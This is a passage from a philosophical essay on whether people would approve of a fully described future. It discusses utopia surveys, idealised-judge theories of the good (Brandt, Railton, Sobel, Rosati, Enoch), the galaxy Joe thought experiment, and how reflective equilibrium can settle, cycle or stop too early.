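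He illustrates this with *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day, choose their own jobs and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. He grants that each of these sounds like an improvement for most people, but when he pictures them all together, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. His unease grows when he learns that the community raises children communally and that thanking someone personally is taboo. Miles, in *Introduction*, makes the related complaint that literary utopias such as Thomas More's prescribe daily life in too much detail and are too far from contemporary reality.

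A writer can avoid making a future sound dull by staying abstract, as the freedom text does, but Karnofsky points out that readers then have little to picture and the vision isn't very compelling. Adding more detail makes the future sound dull again.

We shouldn't extrapolate from this to an exhaustive description, because the sameness is partly a result of brevity. Two paragraphs have room for one way of life, but an account of 8 billion people would include monks, gamblers and people who dislike tennis, if the future contained them. It would also include the quarrels and failed ambitions that a summary omits, so a good future might well sound less dull at full length. Strangeness is different, because a longer account may contain more things that the reader finds odd.

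Single properties did much better in the survey than whole worlds. In Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, the statements "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all score 4.5 or higher. Someone who reads that no one goes hungry probably imagines the present world with enough food and nothing else changed. A complete future gives them far more to object to. If a reader had an independent 95% chance of liking each feature, they would have only a 36% chance of liking twenty out of twenty. A judge who insisted on liking everything would therefore reject nearly every future, so a workable standard has to allow for some things the judge dislikes in a good future.

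The survey is limited evidence about the standard in other ways too. An average below 4 is compatible with most people approving, since the midpoint of the scale is 3. The poll may also have asked the wrong question for this purpose. According to *What if AI development goes well*, it was meant to find out which utopia people would most like to live in, and someone can think a society is good without wanting to move there. A commenter on *The long term future*, discussing a different Positly survey, recommends either a nationally representative sample or a controlled trial with a comparison group that reads nothing. Karnofsky's poll is reasonable evidence that short descriptions of utopias leave people lukewarm, but weak evidence about what the same people would say after a year of reading.

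People may agree more about a good future when they describe it themselves. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, studied the utopias of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Majorities of their samples converged on four types: Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. All four types appeared in every country, though how common each was varied. This convergence gives some hope that a future could win wide approval, but two people who both want a Modern Green society could still disagree about a detailed history of one. That some people want a Primitivist society and others a Futurist one also suggests that no single way of life would please everybody.

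*UtopiaBench* proposes ranking written scenarios of futures shaped by advanced AI according to how good, specific and plausible they are. The prototype uses an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each new submission, so the results don't show how people would judge the scenarios. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* came first, although the ranking's creator does not consider it a great vision of utopia. One commenter objects that the essay makes claims about separate aspects of life and never depicts a coherent future. If the commenter is right, the essay's high rank would fit Karnofsky's finding that attractive properties are easier to approve of than a whole world, though one model's ranking is weak evidence.

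### A reader from 1026

The test should lead people to reject bad utopias, but the more serious objection is that they would also reject futures that really are good. Karnofsky thinks a description of today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived 1,000 years ago, or even 50 years ago, although today is probably much better on the whole. If they would have been wrong to reject our world, there is no obvious reason to trust our judgment of a description of the year 3026.

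A commenter on *What if AI development goes well* imagines explaining modern Western society to an educated subject of a medieval monarchy. The subject would wonder how anyone keeps order when the head of state has neither royal blood nor God's appointment. He would doubt that peasants, especially peasant women, could learn to read and do intellectual work. He would also ask why God doesn't send floods, plagues and famines to punish a society that runs on lending at interest.

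Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that a successful future would shock and frighten people today. It would "discomfort us because it is better", not because it had a hidden flaw or because someone had used evil means to reach it. He expects that Benjamin Franklin, brought to the early twenty-first century, would be amazed, disgusted and frightened even if he agreed that life had improved. He suspects that invented utopias fail partly because writers try to make them comforting and safe.

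He also warns that "I shock you therefore I'm right" is a bad argument. Most possible changes make things worse, so very few of the futures that shock people do so because they are improvements.

If we treat the verdict as evidence, the effect of all this depends on how often judges reject good and bad futures, and on how common good futures are among the candidates. Suppose that judges would reject 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones. We would learn almost nothing from a rejection, since it is nearly as likely either way. We would learn more from an approval, since a good future is ten times as likely as a bad one to be approved. However, if there are 100 bad futures for every good one, ten out of eleven approved futures will still be bad. A test that rejects many good futures is therefore tolerable only when the candidates are already fairly promising, or when the test is extremely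 good at catching bad ones.

The argument also assumes that the medieval reader would be wrong about the present. Under the constitutive use, he can't be wrong if he is the judge and is fully informed. Calling his answer a false rejection requires another standard, such as our own verdict or the one he would have reached under better conditions.

A full description would answer some of his objections but not others. His fear of divine punishment is partly a prediction, and he could check it against the record of a society that has lent at interest for centuries and in which nearly all children in rich countries live to grow up. The description would also show him that peasant women can learn to read. But he may believe that a ruler without God's sanction is illegitimate however well the country runs, and facts about how well it runs don't contradict that. The argument for false rejection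 is strongest where he recoils because of mistakes or unfamiliarity. Where he recoils because of his values, the disagreement is about whose values should decide.

### Whether acquaintance removes the shock

Yudkowsky's prediction is about people dropped into the future "without slow adaptation", so one could reply that a good future would stop frightening the person judging it once they knew it well enough.

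Many features of the modern world would horrify a person from 300 years ago, but Karnofsky thinks that someone who lived through all 300 years, one step at a time, might feel fine about them. His example is casual sex. In *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that has abolished unhappiness and most choice, everyone is promiscuous. Many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but those who prefer monogamy rarely face pressure to give it up. A reader of the novel imagines the change happening to everyone at once, while in reality different people made different choices. Some of the reader's shock therefore comes from an inaccurate picture, which a full description could correct.

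Yudkowsky's own experience gives the reply some support. He tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, by adding any arguably good idea that offended him. For example, he abolished science textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason it's rude to give away the ending of a film. As he filled in the details, the world began to appeal to him. He started to think that textbooks might take the fun out of science, and that competition between people, which had appalled him, might be a legitimate motive. He couldn't find another world that shocked him as much.

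This is one man's account of a world he made up. He may have come to understand that world better, or he may have talked himself into it. He leans towards the second worry, since he calls the vision dangerously seductive and suspects that it is emotionally unwise to picture a better future in too much detail. If familiarity makes *any* future more appealing, a long description will lead people to reject fewer good futures but accept more bad ones. Three hundred gradual steps could also lead to the world where everyone lies on the ground, with each generation only slightly more content to stay there than the one before.

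An experiment could test whether a strange future becomes less shocking because readers understand it or because they get used to it. Researchers would write pairs of accounts of equally strange worlds, one with a serious harm that takes some reading to discover. They would randomly assign participants to read a one-page summary, a hundred pages in one sitting, or a hundred pages over two months. If understanding removes the shock, ratings of the better world should rise with length and ratings of the harmful one should fall. If both rise, familiarity is probably the cause. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which world was better, so the harm should be something almost nobody disputes, such as widespread torture.

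In a useful second test, participants could rate an unlabelled description of a foreign country, live there for a year and then rate it again. Kühberger mentions research that gives a small hint that experience matters. In it, the effect of labels like "80% lean" shrank or vanished once people had tried the product. But trying a food takes much less time than getting used to a society. Whether further thought could replace living in a future depends on how well reflection works.

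### Dislike of the future and attachment to the present

Even a judge who understands a future perfectly may reject it because it isn't the life she has. This problem arises with Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they want while their bodies float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which looks like evidence that they care about reality as well as pleasure. In experiments published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked participants to suppose that their present life was already a simulation and to choose whether to leave it. Many chose to stay. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, they should have wanted to leave, so attachment to their existing lives seems to explain at least part of the usual refusal.

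The same reversal works on a described future. A researcher could ask one group of readers whether they would trade the present for that future, and ask another group to imagine that they have always lived in it and could trade it for the world of 2026. If both groups decline, the first group's refusal is poor evidence that the future is bad. If the second group is eager to leave, something is probably wrong with that future.

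Karnofsky compares imagined worlds that differ in how closely they resemble the present. The closest is today's world with only cancer removed, which hardly anyone could oppose. The furthest is a world of constant maximum pleasure, which many people regard as a dystopia. In a world between these two, everyone is healthy and comfortable and people compete to make extraordinary art and games, but there are still jealousy, cliques and disappointed careers. He then imagines a version of this world in which nearly everyone has learned, through meditation and similar practices, to suffer much less from these things. He says this version feels somewhat more dull, homogeneous and alien than the one with more misery.

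He also describes a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds. Citizens start in the room, choose a door, and decide in advance how and when they will be able to reconsider. He finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the worlds behind the doors. It is useful for judging the worlds because a person in the waiting room has no existing life to defend, so her choice depends more on the worlds themselves. But a real judge can only imagine being in the room, and her existing tastes still influence her choice.

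Attachment may not always be a bias. A man who would not trade his marriage for a happier one with a stranger has made no mistake, and he would presumably refuse the reverse trade if he had married the stranger. His refusal is a sound guide to what he should do with his own life. But the standard is about whether a future is good, and he can think both marriages good while refusing to leave whichever one he is in.

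## Choosing who judges and how much they know

The judge so far has mostly been an ordinary person, such as the mother, who could read only a tiny part of a full description. To get her verdict on the rest, we have to suppose she has more time, a better memory or a better imagination. The more we add, the less clear it is that the verdict is still hers.

Philosophers met this problem while working on a narrower question, which is what makes a life good for the person who lives it. They have mostly considered four candidates for the judge:

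- the person as she is now
- the same person, once she knows the relevant facts
- the same person, once she has also imagined those facts vividly
- a fully informed version of her, who says what the actual person should want

The question is narrower because some of a person's desires have nothing to do with her own good. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that theories of this kind, including John Stuart Mill's, have traditionally left out some informed desires, which allows for cases where a person knowingly sacrifices her own good. There is no reason for the standard to leave out these desires. If the mother minds what happens to the captives, that counts, whether or not it makes her own life worse.

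### What each addition corrects

Suppose the mother's current judgment determines whether a future is good. Then she is right to call the future good when she hears that her daughter will be well by March, and right to call it bad an hour later when she hears about the kidnappings. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues against a similar view, that something is wrong for you just because you disapprove of it. If that view were true, nobody could hold a mistaken moral attitude, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection would be pointless.

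If people's good is defined by what they would want with more facts, what they want now can be mistaken. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In another, a man has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Her mistake is a small-scale version of a false acceptance, and his is a small-scale version of a false rejection.

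The pineapple also shows why facts may not be enough. The man could memorise the fruit's chemistry and still not want any, because he doesn't know how it tastes. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who asked for a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual". Lewis went further by requiring full imaginative acquaintance. As Sobel reads him, the judge needs completely accurate powers of imagination but doesn't have to know every truth.

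The judge has to picture the whole future vividly, though. If the mother pictures only her daughter, she will judge the future by how her daughter fares, and if she pictures one captive in detail and the rest of the world only vaguely, she will probably judge it by how that captive fares.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt gave the best-known procedure for producing a vividly informed judge, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. In Brandt's procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this procedure,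 and rational otherwise. Brandt then proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

Brandt's procedure did not allow anyone to influence the person through prestige, reward, punishment, evaluative language or artificially induced states such as relaxation, because he thought each of these could introduce somebody's values. The ban on evaluative language matches the earlier worry about the word "cruelly" in a description. Brandt's rules would also exclude having an admired scientist read the description aloud in a soothing voice.

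Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different representations can produce different desires. The professor might learn about the traffic from a table of average journey times, a film of the freeway at half past five or a novel about a commuter. All three could be accurate, and he might accept the job after the table and refuse it after the film. If so, there is no single answer to what he would want after facing the facts unless someone specifies which representation is ideally vivid.

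This problem is harder to fix than the wording effects in the disease problem. Those arise from differences between two sentences, and a careful writer can reduce them by stating each fact in several ways. Showing the professor the table, the film and the novel doesn't obviously work, because he could see them in different orders and for different lengths of time. A more promising answer is to give special weight to one representation, the experience of living in Los Angeles. That requires a judge who can experience every option.

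Sennett mainly objects that the facts may not change a person's desires at all. An alcoholic may lose his family, his job and his friends, understand all of it and still want to drink. His desire survives the procedure, so Brandt has to call it rational. Brandt accepted this, writing that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing extinguishes them, and that these count as rational by his definition. Sennett thinks such cases are paradigms of irrationality.

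The standard has the same weakness, and more is at stake than one man's drinking. A judge who learned as a child to despise some group may read the full description of their lives and still approve of a future in which that group suffers. Sennett suggests a useful correction to the terms, though it doesn't solve the problem. We could call a desire irrational if facts would change it, rational if facts would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if facts have no effect. The judge's approval would then be non-rational, and anyone who uses verdicts as evidence would know that the description had not affected it.

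### One mind and many lives

To compare two lives fairly, a judge has to know what each is like for someone who lives it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes relying on a fully informed judge unworkable. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument by going through several ways to inform the judge, each of which fails.

A judge who is only told about the lives may lack information that she could get only from experience. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern summarises, has a hard time seeing why knowing what something is like should matter for evaluating it, and thinks a judge could assess a life from true statements about it. That seems right for many lives. Nobody needs to spend a day with angry baboons to know that a day with a good book is better, a comparison that comes from the comments on Gwern's post. Tupa's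 view is less convincing for the taste of pineapple, which a report may not convey.

The judge could live through the lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories of earlier lives would change how she experienced later ones. Sobel's 2009 paper gives the example of first kisses. Someone who has already had many kisses cannot experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Or suppose the judge starves in her twelfth life and is then born into a future where nobody has ever gone hungry. She will be grateful at every meal. The people who live there don't feel that gratitude, so her impression of their lives is too favourable.

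The obvious fix is to make the judge forget each life before the next one starts, so that a first kiss, for example, feels like a first kiss in every life. But she still has to reach a single verdict on all the lives. If she gives her opinion at the end of each one, from the outlook she has then, her opinions may conflict. She may think gambling is a waste of time after forty years in a monastery, but pity monks after forty years in casinos. A rule could weigh these opinions, but the rule would then determine the verdict, and somebody would have to choose it. A defender can also hope that a fully informed judge would reach the same opinion after every life, but this is hard to believe because forgetting removes most of what she would share with her earlier selves.

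*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the difficulty as finding a stable standard when the preferences that set it are unstable. The hard case is someone who, whichever of two lives he chooses, will then prefer the other. The same problem affects theories in which a person's good is partly objective, if preferences decide between lives of equal worth.

The last option is a judge who gets all her memories back and holds every life in mind at once. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) argues against this sort of judge. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Your tastes would be the same after eating liquorice as after eating peach, but they would differ between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, because each requires a certain sort of person to appreciate it. A judge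 who could fully appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a judge leads to vexing problems, not that such a judge is impossible. In a 1997 thesis that Gwern also summarises, Gerald Beaulieu argued that a judge with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. People do something like this on a small scale. A woman who lost her faith at thirty can often remember what prayer was like without starting to pray again. But she remembers it as someone who no longer believes, and Sobel could reply that this is the same problem with memory.

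Loeb's objection is more practical: it would take lifetimes to learn enough. Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful mind need not share our limits. Loeb appeals to the laws of psychology, but Gwern doesn't accept that these are laws, since physics allows many kinds of mind besides the human kind. So the judge may be possible if she need not be much like a person. But this weakens the reason for asking her, which was that she was a version of a particular person.

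Gwern's other reply is that the argument depends on too strict a standard, that the judge must never err. If she may sometimes err, she can occasionally contradict herself or work with incomplete information. He adds that no moral system could be perfect. He cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that implies no general procedure can answer every interesting question about what a program will do. Someone could always build a case in which the right action depended on the answer to such a question.

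This reply works well if verdicts are evidence about which futures are good. It works less well if the judge's verdict is what makes a future good, because she then can't be wrong, except perhaps about what a still better judge would say. Someone who holds that second view might do better with a suggestion from a commenter on Gwern's post that a theory of value shouldn't settle every case. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Similarly, if some of a person's informed selves would recommend one life and some another, we can say that neither life is better for her.

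These problems still arise even though the standard requires a verdict on one future rather than a ranking of lives. If that future contains both monks and gamblers, its judge has to appreciate both. She can probably reach a verdict when nearly every outlook supports it, as with a world of widespread torture. The argument applies mainly to futures that look splendid from inside one way of life and empty from inside another.

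### The adviser

The informed person's own wants may be useless to the actual one. A version of the mother who knows all of medicine has no wish for a second opinion, but the real mother, who knows very little, should get one. Peter Railton therefore asked a different question of the informed self. On his account, what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation while fully and vividly informed about it, and free of errors in reasoning. Write A for the actual person and A⁺ for the informed one:

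> x is good for A exactly when A⁺, considering A's situation, would want A to want x

Applying the same move to the standard means we ask the judge whether she would want the actual people she speaks for to want a given future, rather than whether she would enjoy it herself. She can then recommend a future full of things she finds tedious.

Rosati doubts that A has to heed A⁺'s advice. She holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and A⁺ may care about other things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathize with the friends to know what this is like for them, and may then want her to stop. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what her adviser wants, much as a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of himself who loves chocolate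 wants him to. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them.

If they wouldn't, the theory has a serious problem, because it was supposed to prevent this. Loeb explains its appeal partly by asking why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it has nothing to do with her motives. He argues that it doesn't help to suppose everyone has an extra desire to pursue their good, whatever it turns out to be, because we can then ask why anyone should have that desire. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition behind these theories, that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the ends of the person living it.

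Defenders answer that a good can connect with someone who doesn't want it yet. Sobel, who was much more sympathetic to these theories in 2009 than in 1994, gives the example of a parent who says "try it, you might like it". He also observes that visitors ask local people which restaurants are good, and that it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires she would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to her. Rosati makes a related point, that people hold ideals about what sort of person to be which conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are among the person's motives. On this view, the blunt woman's adviser may speak for her if she wishes she were kinder.

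These answers work well when the adviser differs from the actual person only in what she knows, as when the visitor learns about a restaurant but keeps her taste in food. They work less well when the adviser needed a new capacity, such as empathy, to learn something. If the blunt woman has no wish to be kinder, hearing how her friends feel may not move her, and it is hard to see what else in her the advice could appeal to.

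Even a willing listener may not be able to use the advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self cannot reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me to have. On this view, I must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so the advice can't go beyond what my informed self could reliably convey to me. In Conitzer's story, a fully informed ant might know all about the fungus, but an ordinary ant would have no reason to act on a warning it couldn't understand.

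Sobel's 1994 paper also raises the possibility that the choices would drive the adviser mad, or that she would find our lives pathetic and wish us dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating an ideal judge like a human being, but the objection may have some merit. Someone who knows far richer lives than ours might give a low verdict to the best future we could have. A designer would then face a mistaken rejection that more information could not correct.

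Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that the limitations idealisation removes do much to shape what we value. People value promises partly because they can't see the future, and admire explorers partly because nobody knew what they would find. A judge who has never been ignorant of anything may not understand why people value promises or admire explorers.

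One response is to require the judge to know less. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories in which the judge knows everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept one in which the person knows everything she is *capable* of knowing. Murphy similarly suggests that a more modest information requirement might escape both Rosati's criticisms and Sobel's. This judge still speaks for the actual person, but she may approve of a future because of ignorance she cannot overcome. It is also hard to decide how much she should know. Loeb objects that if only the science of a person's own day counts, her good depends implausibly on when she was born. For example, clean water would not have been part of a medieval patient's good, because nobody had yet discovered germs.

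### Galaxy Joe

A thought experiment about a man called Joe shows how full information might affect a judge. A human brain can't hold all the facts about a future, so the experiment gives Joe's informed self, called galaxy Joe, a brain the size of a galaxy and as efficient as physics allows. Galaxy Joe grew out of Joe's psychology, and by hypothesis Joe would come to share his values by going through the same process.

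Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world. In it, light bounces in enormously complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something Joe has no concept for. When Joe asks what is good about it, galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, without much confidence in either comparison. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see its appeal, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

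Joe has no good way to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien who likes mirrors. He can't rely on the process as a guarantee, because a blow to the head could also give him new values and leave him glad of the change. And if galaxy Joe's values are supposed to settle what is good for Joe, then Joe can't reject any galaxy Joe whose values conflict with his own.

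We seem to be unsure about this because Joe is human. Most of us would not hesitate with a dog. An owner deciding whether to have a sick dog put down asks whether it is in pain. She would be unlikely to think of consulting a being with a galaxy-sized brain that had once been the dog, and if she did, she might not give its preferences much weight. Anyone who would defer to galaxy Joe but not to the dog's counterpart has to explain what makes humans different.

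A smaller change to Joe gives a more trustworthy judge. One such judge is a ghost version of Joe who can go anywhere in space and time, watch anyone's life for as long as he likes, and rewind events to see how they would have gone otherwise, but who can't think any thought that Joe couldn't. The ghost would notice the kidnappings in the laboratory, and Joe would have good reason to believe him when he said "don't", but the ghost would miss whatever galaxy Joe sees in the mirrors.

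A judge's authority rises with knowledge at first, since the mother's verdict is worth more once she has heard about the captives. It begins to fall somewhere after the ghost, when the additions start to change what the judge can care about as well as what he can see. A designer could require approval from both Joe and galaxy Joe. The mirrors would then fail, because Joe can't see anything good in them. The puppies might pass, since galaxy Joe can think them a poor use of a universe and still call them good, which is enough for a yes-or-no verdict. But if galaxy Joe was right, playing safe would sacrifice an enormous amount of value without anyone in the puppy world finding out.

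### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks what reason anyone could have for improving the judge. Sobel sets out the argument in detail. Suppose you look at your watch to find out the time. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a better watch is more likely to show it. But if the reading on your watch *made* it that time, there would be no reason to charge the battery, because whatever the watch showed would be correct.

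Enoch's point is harmless if the standard is used evidentially, with approval as a sign that the future is good, because a rested, informed judge is more reliable. If the standard is used constitutively, so that approval makes the future good, it is puzzling why a tired and ignorant judge's approval shouldn't count just as much. Enoch thinks that people who base value on attitudes face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to use actual attitudes, but these give hopeless results. Idealised attitudes give better results, but the only good reason to use them assumes the independent truth that they deny.

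Enoch considers several defences of idealisation. One is that it gives the right answers. He replies that we could construct many theories to fit the answers we want, so a theory needs some other reason in its favour. Lewis suggested another defence, that we already trust people more when they have imagined the options fully. Enoch agrees, but thinks we do so because we believe in independent values, even if that belief is false. He concedes that idealisation is easier to defend for someone who says our ordinary idea of value is confused and offers idealised attitudes as a replacement. Sobel notes that many prominent defenders, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, offered their theories in that spirit, so the concession weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably.

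Sobel answers that the judge does have an independent truth to get right, but it concerns what the options are like, not how good they are. When experts test which ice cream someone likes best, they clean her palate between samples and vary the order so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the lingering taste of toothpaste. They can do this double-blind, without knowing which flavour ought to win. Similarly, the mother who approves of the cure without knowing about the captives has, in a sense, approved of a different future that she mistook for the one with captives.

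He also thinks Enoch's suspicion is psychologically implausible, because nobody who wanted to rig a theory would choose an idealised judge, whose opinions are so hard to know. This argument seems weaker than the one about ice cream. A judge whose opinions nobody can check is also convenient, since everyone can assume she agrees with them.

Enoch holds that defenders start from actual desires because they don't want a person's good to be alien to her. Sobel denies that actual desires have this advantage, because people feel alienated from some of the desires they have, such as a craving they want to be rid of, and usually don't feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Donald Hubin keeps actual desires but counts only what a person already wants for its own sake, and uses information to find the means. On this view the mother always wanted a cure that harmed nobody,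 and the facts only show that this isn't one. Enoch says that Hubin, too, needs a reason for counting some desires and ignoring others. Sobel concludes from this that Enoch's starting point gives authority to every desire a person has, including those she disowns, and he finds it incoherent to recommend that as the way to avoid alienation. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

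The ice-cream reply seems to justify giving the judge facts and presenting them vividly, because both make her picture of the future more accurate. It doesn't justify making her kinder, calmer or more consistent, unless she needs to be kinder or calmer to see that future accurately. Firth's observer was dispassionate and disinterested as well as informed, and Sobel's reason supports only the requirement that she be informed. It also depends on an accurate forecast being possible. Sobel says that an idealisation that can't guarantee one loses its best rationale, and his 1994 paper gives one of the main arguments that no idealisation can.

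Kauppinen's later answer, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, covers more of the changes that people want to make. It goes back to Hume and Adam Smith, who began from the practical problems that arise when everybody acts on their first reactions. To avoid these problems, people learn to discount reactions formed in some circumstances and to count those formed in others. They treat certain points of view as authoritative because this solves the problems, and they don't have to believe in any truth beyond the reactions. Colour is a similar case. On the account that Norlin mentions, a thing counts as yellow if suitable people would see it as yellow in suitable conditions. Someone who accepts this still has good reason to choose daylight over a red lamp, since people who need to agree about paint have to look at it in the same light.

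On this account, a judge can be ideal in several ways because there are several problems to solve. Kauppinen imagines an entertainer whose dress sense deserves admiration but who is mean to her assistants. She is aesthetically but not morally admirable, and examining the attitude of admiration more closely won't tell us which of these matters. Approval of a future is ambiguous in the same way. A judge might find a future magnificent as a spectacle but appalling as a place to live, so the standard has to specify the point of view from which a future counts as good.

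He also distinguishes having a reason to admire someone from that person being admirable. If sincerely admiring Kim Jong-un would somehow save a hundred dissidents, it might be appropriate to admire him, but that would not make him more admirable. A judge could have a similarly irrelevant reason to approve of a future, for instance if someone had promised to release captives once she sincerely approved of it.

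Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ within theories of this kind. Its roles seem to differ in the standard too. Telling the mother about the laboratory ensures that she judges the right future, whereas calming her down first means deciding which of her reactions should count. Someone has to decide this before she can give a verdict.

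## Reflecting until the verdict stops changing

A judge who is rested, calm and fully informed can still change her mind. Suppose volunteers were paid to test the leukaemia cure, and 40 of them died. The mother reads the whole history on Monday and calls the future good. On Wednesday she reflects that some of the volunteers were too poor to turn the money down, and she calls it bad. By Sunday she has decided that the fee was fair and calls it good again. She had all the facts about the fee on Monday, so both changes came from further thought alone.

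The standard counts a future as good if people would *still* call it good after a full description. If "still" means the moment the description ends, her verdict on Monday counts, and the result depends on when she closes the file. A stricter reading requires reflective endorsement, which is approval that survives further thought about the future and about the approval itself. She then has to ask whether she approved on Monday because the future was good, or because she would have approved of anything that saved her daughter.

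### Steps and stable points

Write K₀ for the mother's convictions when she finishes reading. A step of reflection, such as hearing an argument or comparing two cases, turns one set of convictions into another:

> K₀ → K₁ → K₂ → ...

If V(Kₙ) is her verdict after n steps, the verdict is stable from step n onwards when

> V(Kₘ) = V(Kₙ) for every m ≥ n, whichever permitted steps she takes

Her other convictions can keep changing. She may revise her views on fees and consent for the rest of her life and still always reject a cure that required kidnapping.

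The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of such a process. A person starts with confident judgments about particular cases and looks for general principles that would explain them. When the two conflict, she revises one or the other until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The mother might begin with the judgment that the trial was acceptable and the principle that nobody should buy a risk from someone who can't afford to refuse. She can't keep both, but Rawls's description doesn't determine which one she should give up.

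A small version of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose that a judge compares three populations and that a life at welfare 40 is well worth living.

| Population | Who lives | Total welfare | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 10 at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 people at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

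She finds A+ better than A because it adds ten people who are glad to be alive and harms nobody. She finds B better than A+ because it contains more welfare and shares it equally. But she also finds A better than B because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. These three verdicts form a cycle. Suppose she restores consistency by keeping the first two verdicts she reaches and giving up the third.

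| First two verdicts, in either order | Verdict she gives up | Final ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ beats A, B beats A+ | A beats B | B, A+, A |
| B beats A+, A beats B | A+ beats A | A, B, A+ |
| A+ beats A, A beats B | B beats A+ | A+, A, B |

Each population wins in two of the six possible orders, so whoever chooses which pair the judge sees first helps decide the winner. Because every final ranking is consistent, a judge who wants only consistency has no reason to continue reflecting.

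Suppose instead that she gives up her *oldest* verdict whenever a new one conflicts with the ones she holds, and that each comparison strikes her the same way every time. If she starts with B on top, the thought that A beats B makes her drop the verdict that A+ beats A, so A wins. When she compares A+ with A again, A+ wins, and when she compares B with A+ again, B wins, so she never settles. If she instead gives up whichever verdict she is least sure of, she reaches the same ranking in every order, provided that her confidence doesn't depend on the order. The same three intuitions therefore lead to three stable points, none or one, depending on the rule.

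The circle is harmless if she is willing to call all three populations good, which the standard allows because it requires only a yes or a no. It matters if she refuses to call a future good when she thinks people could have had a better one. With one stable point, the standard then gives a definite answer. With three, the designer has to choose whether to require approval at every stable point, in which case no population passes, or at only one, in which case all three do. With no stable point, there is no settled verdict. Counting such futures as failures is cautious, but some of them may be good.

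Circles like this may also arise within one life. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* imagines improving his situation a little at a time, with more fame, better company or drugs. Each change seems like an improvement, yet he might eventually notice that he prefers the life he started with. Giving each life a single score could not represent these preferences, because the score would have to rise at every step and still end up lower than it began.

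### An end state that judges itself

When reflection does stop, that is weak evidence that it went well. Armstrong, who works on AI safety, points out that a person in search of reflective equilibrium stops when her morality is consistent and she no longer feels any urge to change it. She starts from her original values, but she doesn't have to check the result against them before stopping. Even if the process goes badly wrong, she will still approve of the morality she ends up with.

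He also argues that mistakes tend to make reflection stop too soon. A process that reaches a stable state stays there, so each random error is another chance to get stuck. His example is someone who cares about both preserving human cultures and individual freedom. Balancing the two is complicated, and dropping one is much easier. Once she has dropped a value, she is unlikely to take it up again, because none of her remaining convictions gives her a reason to. The judge who keeps her first two verdicts is in a similar position, since she will find no inconsistency that makes her reconsider the third.

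As a safeguard, one commenter suggests that resolving an inconsistency should never make the person's morality less complex. Armstrong replies that he once proposed something similar. This rule would have prevented the person in his example from dropping either value, but it would also block some real improvements. Another commenter points out that someone with different moral rules for each race could become more consistent by adopting one set for everyone, which would make her morality simpler.

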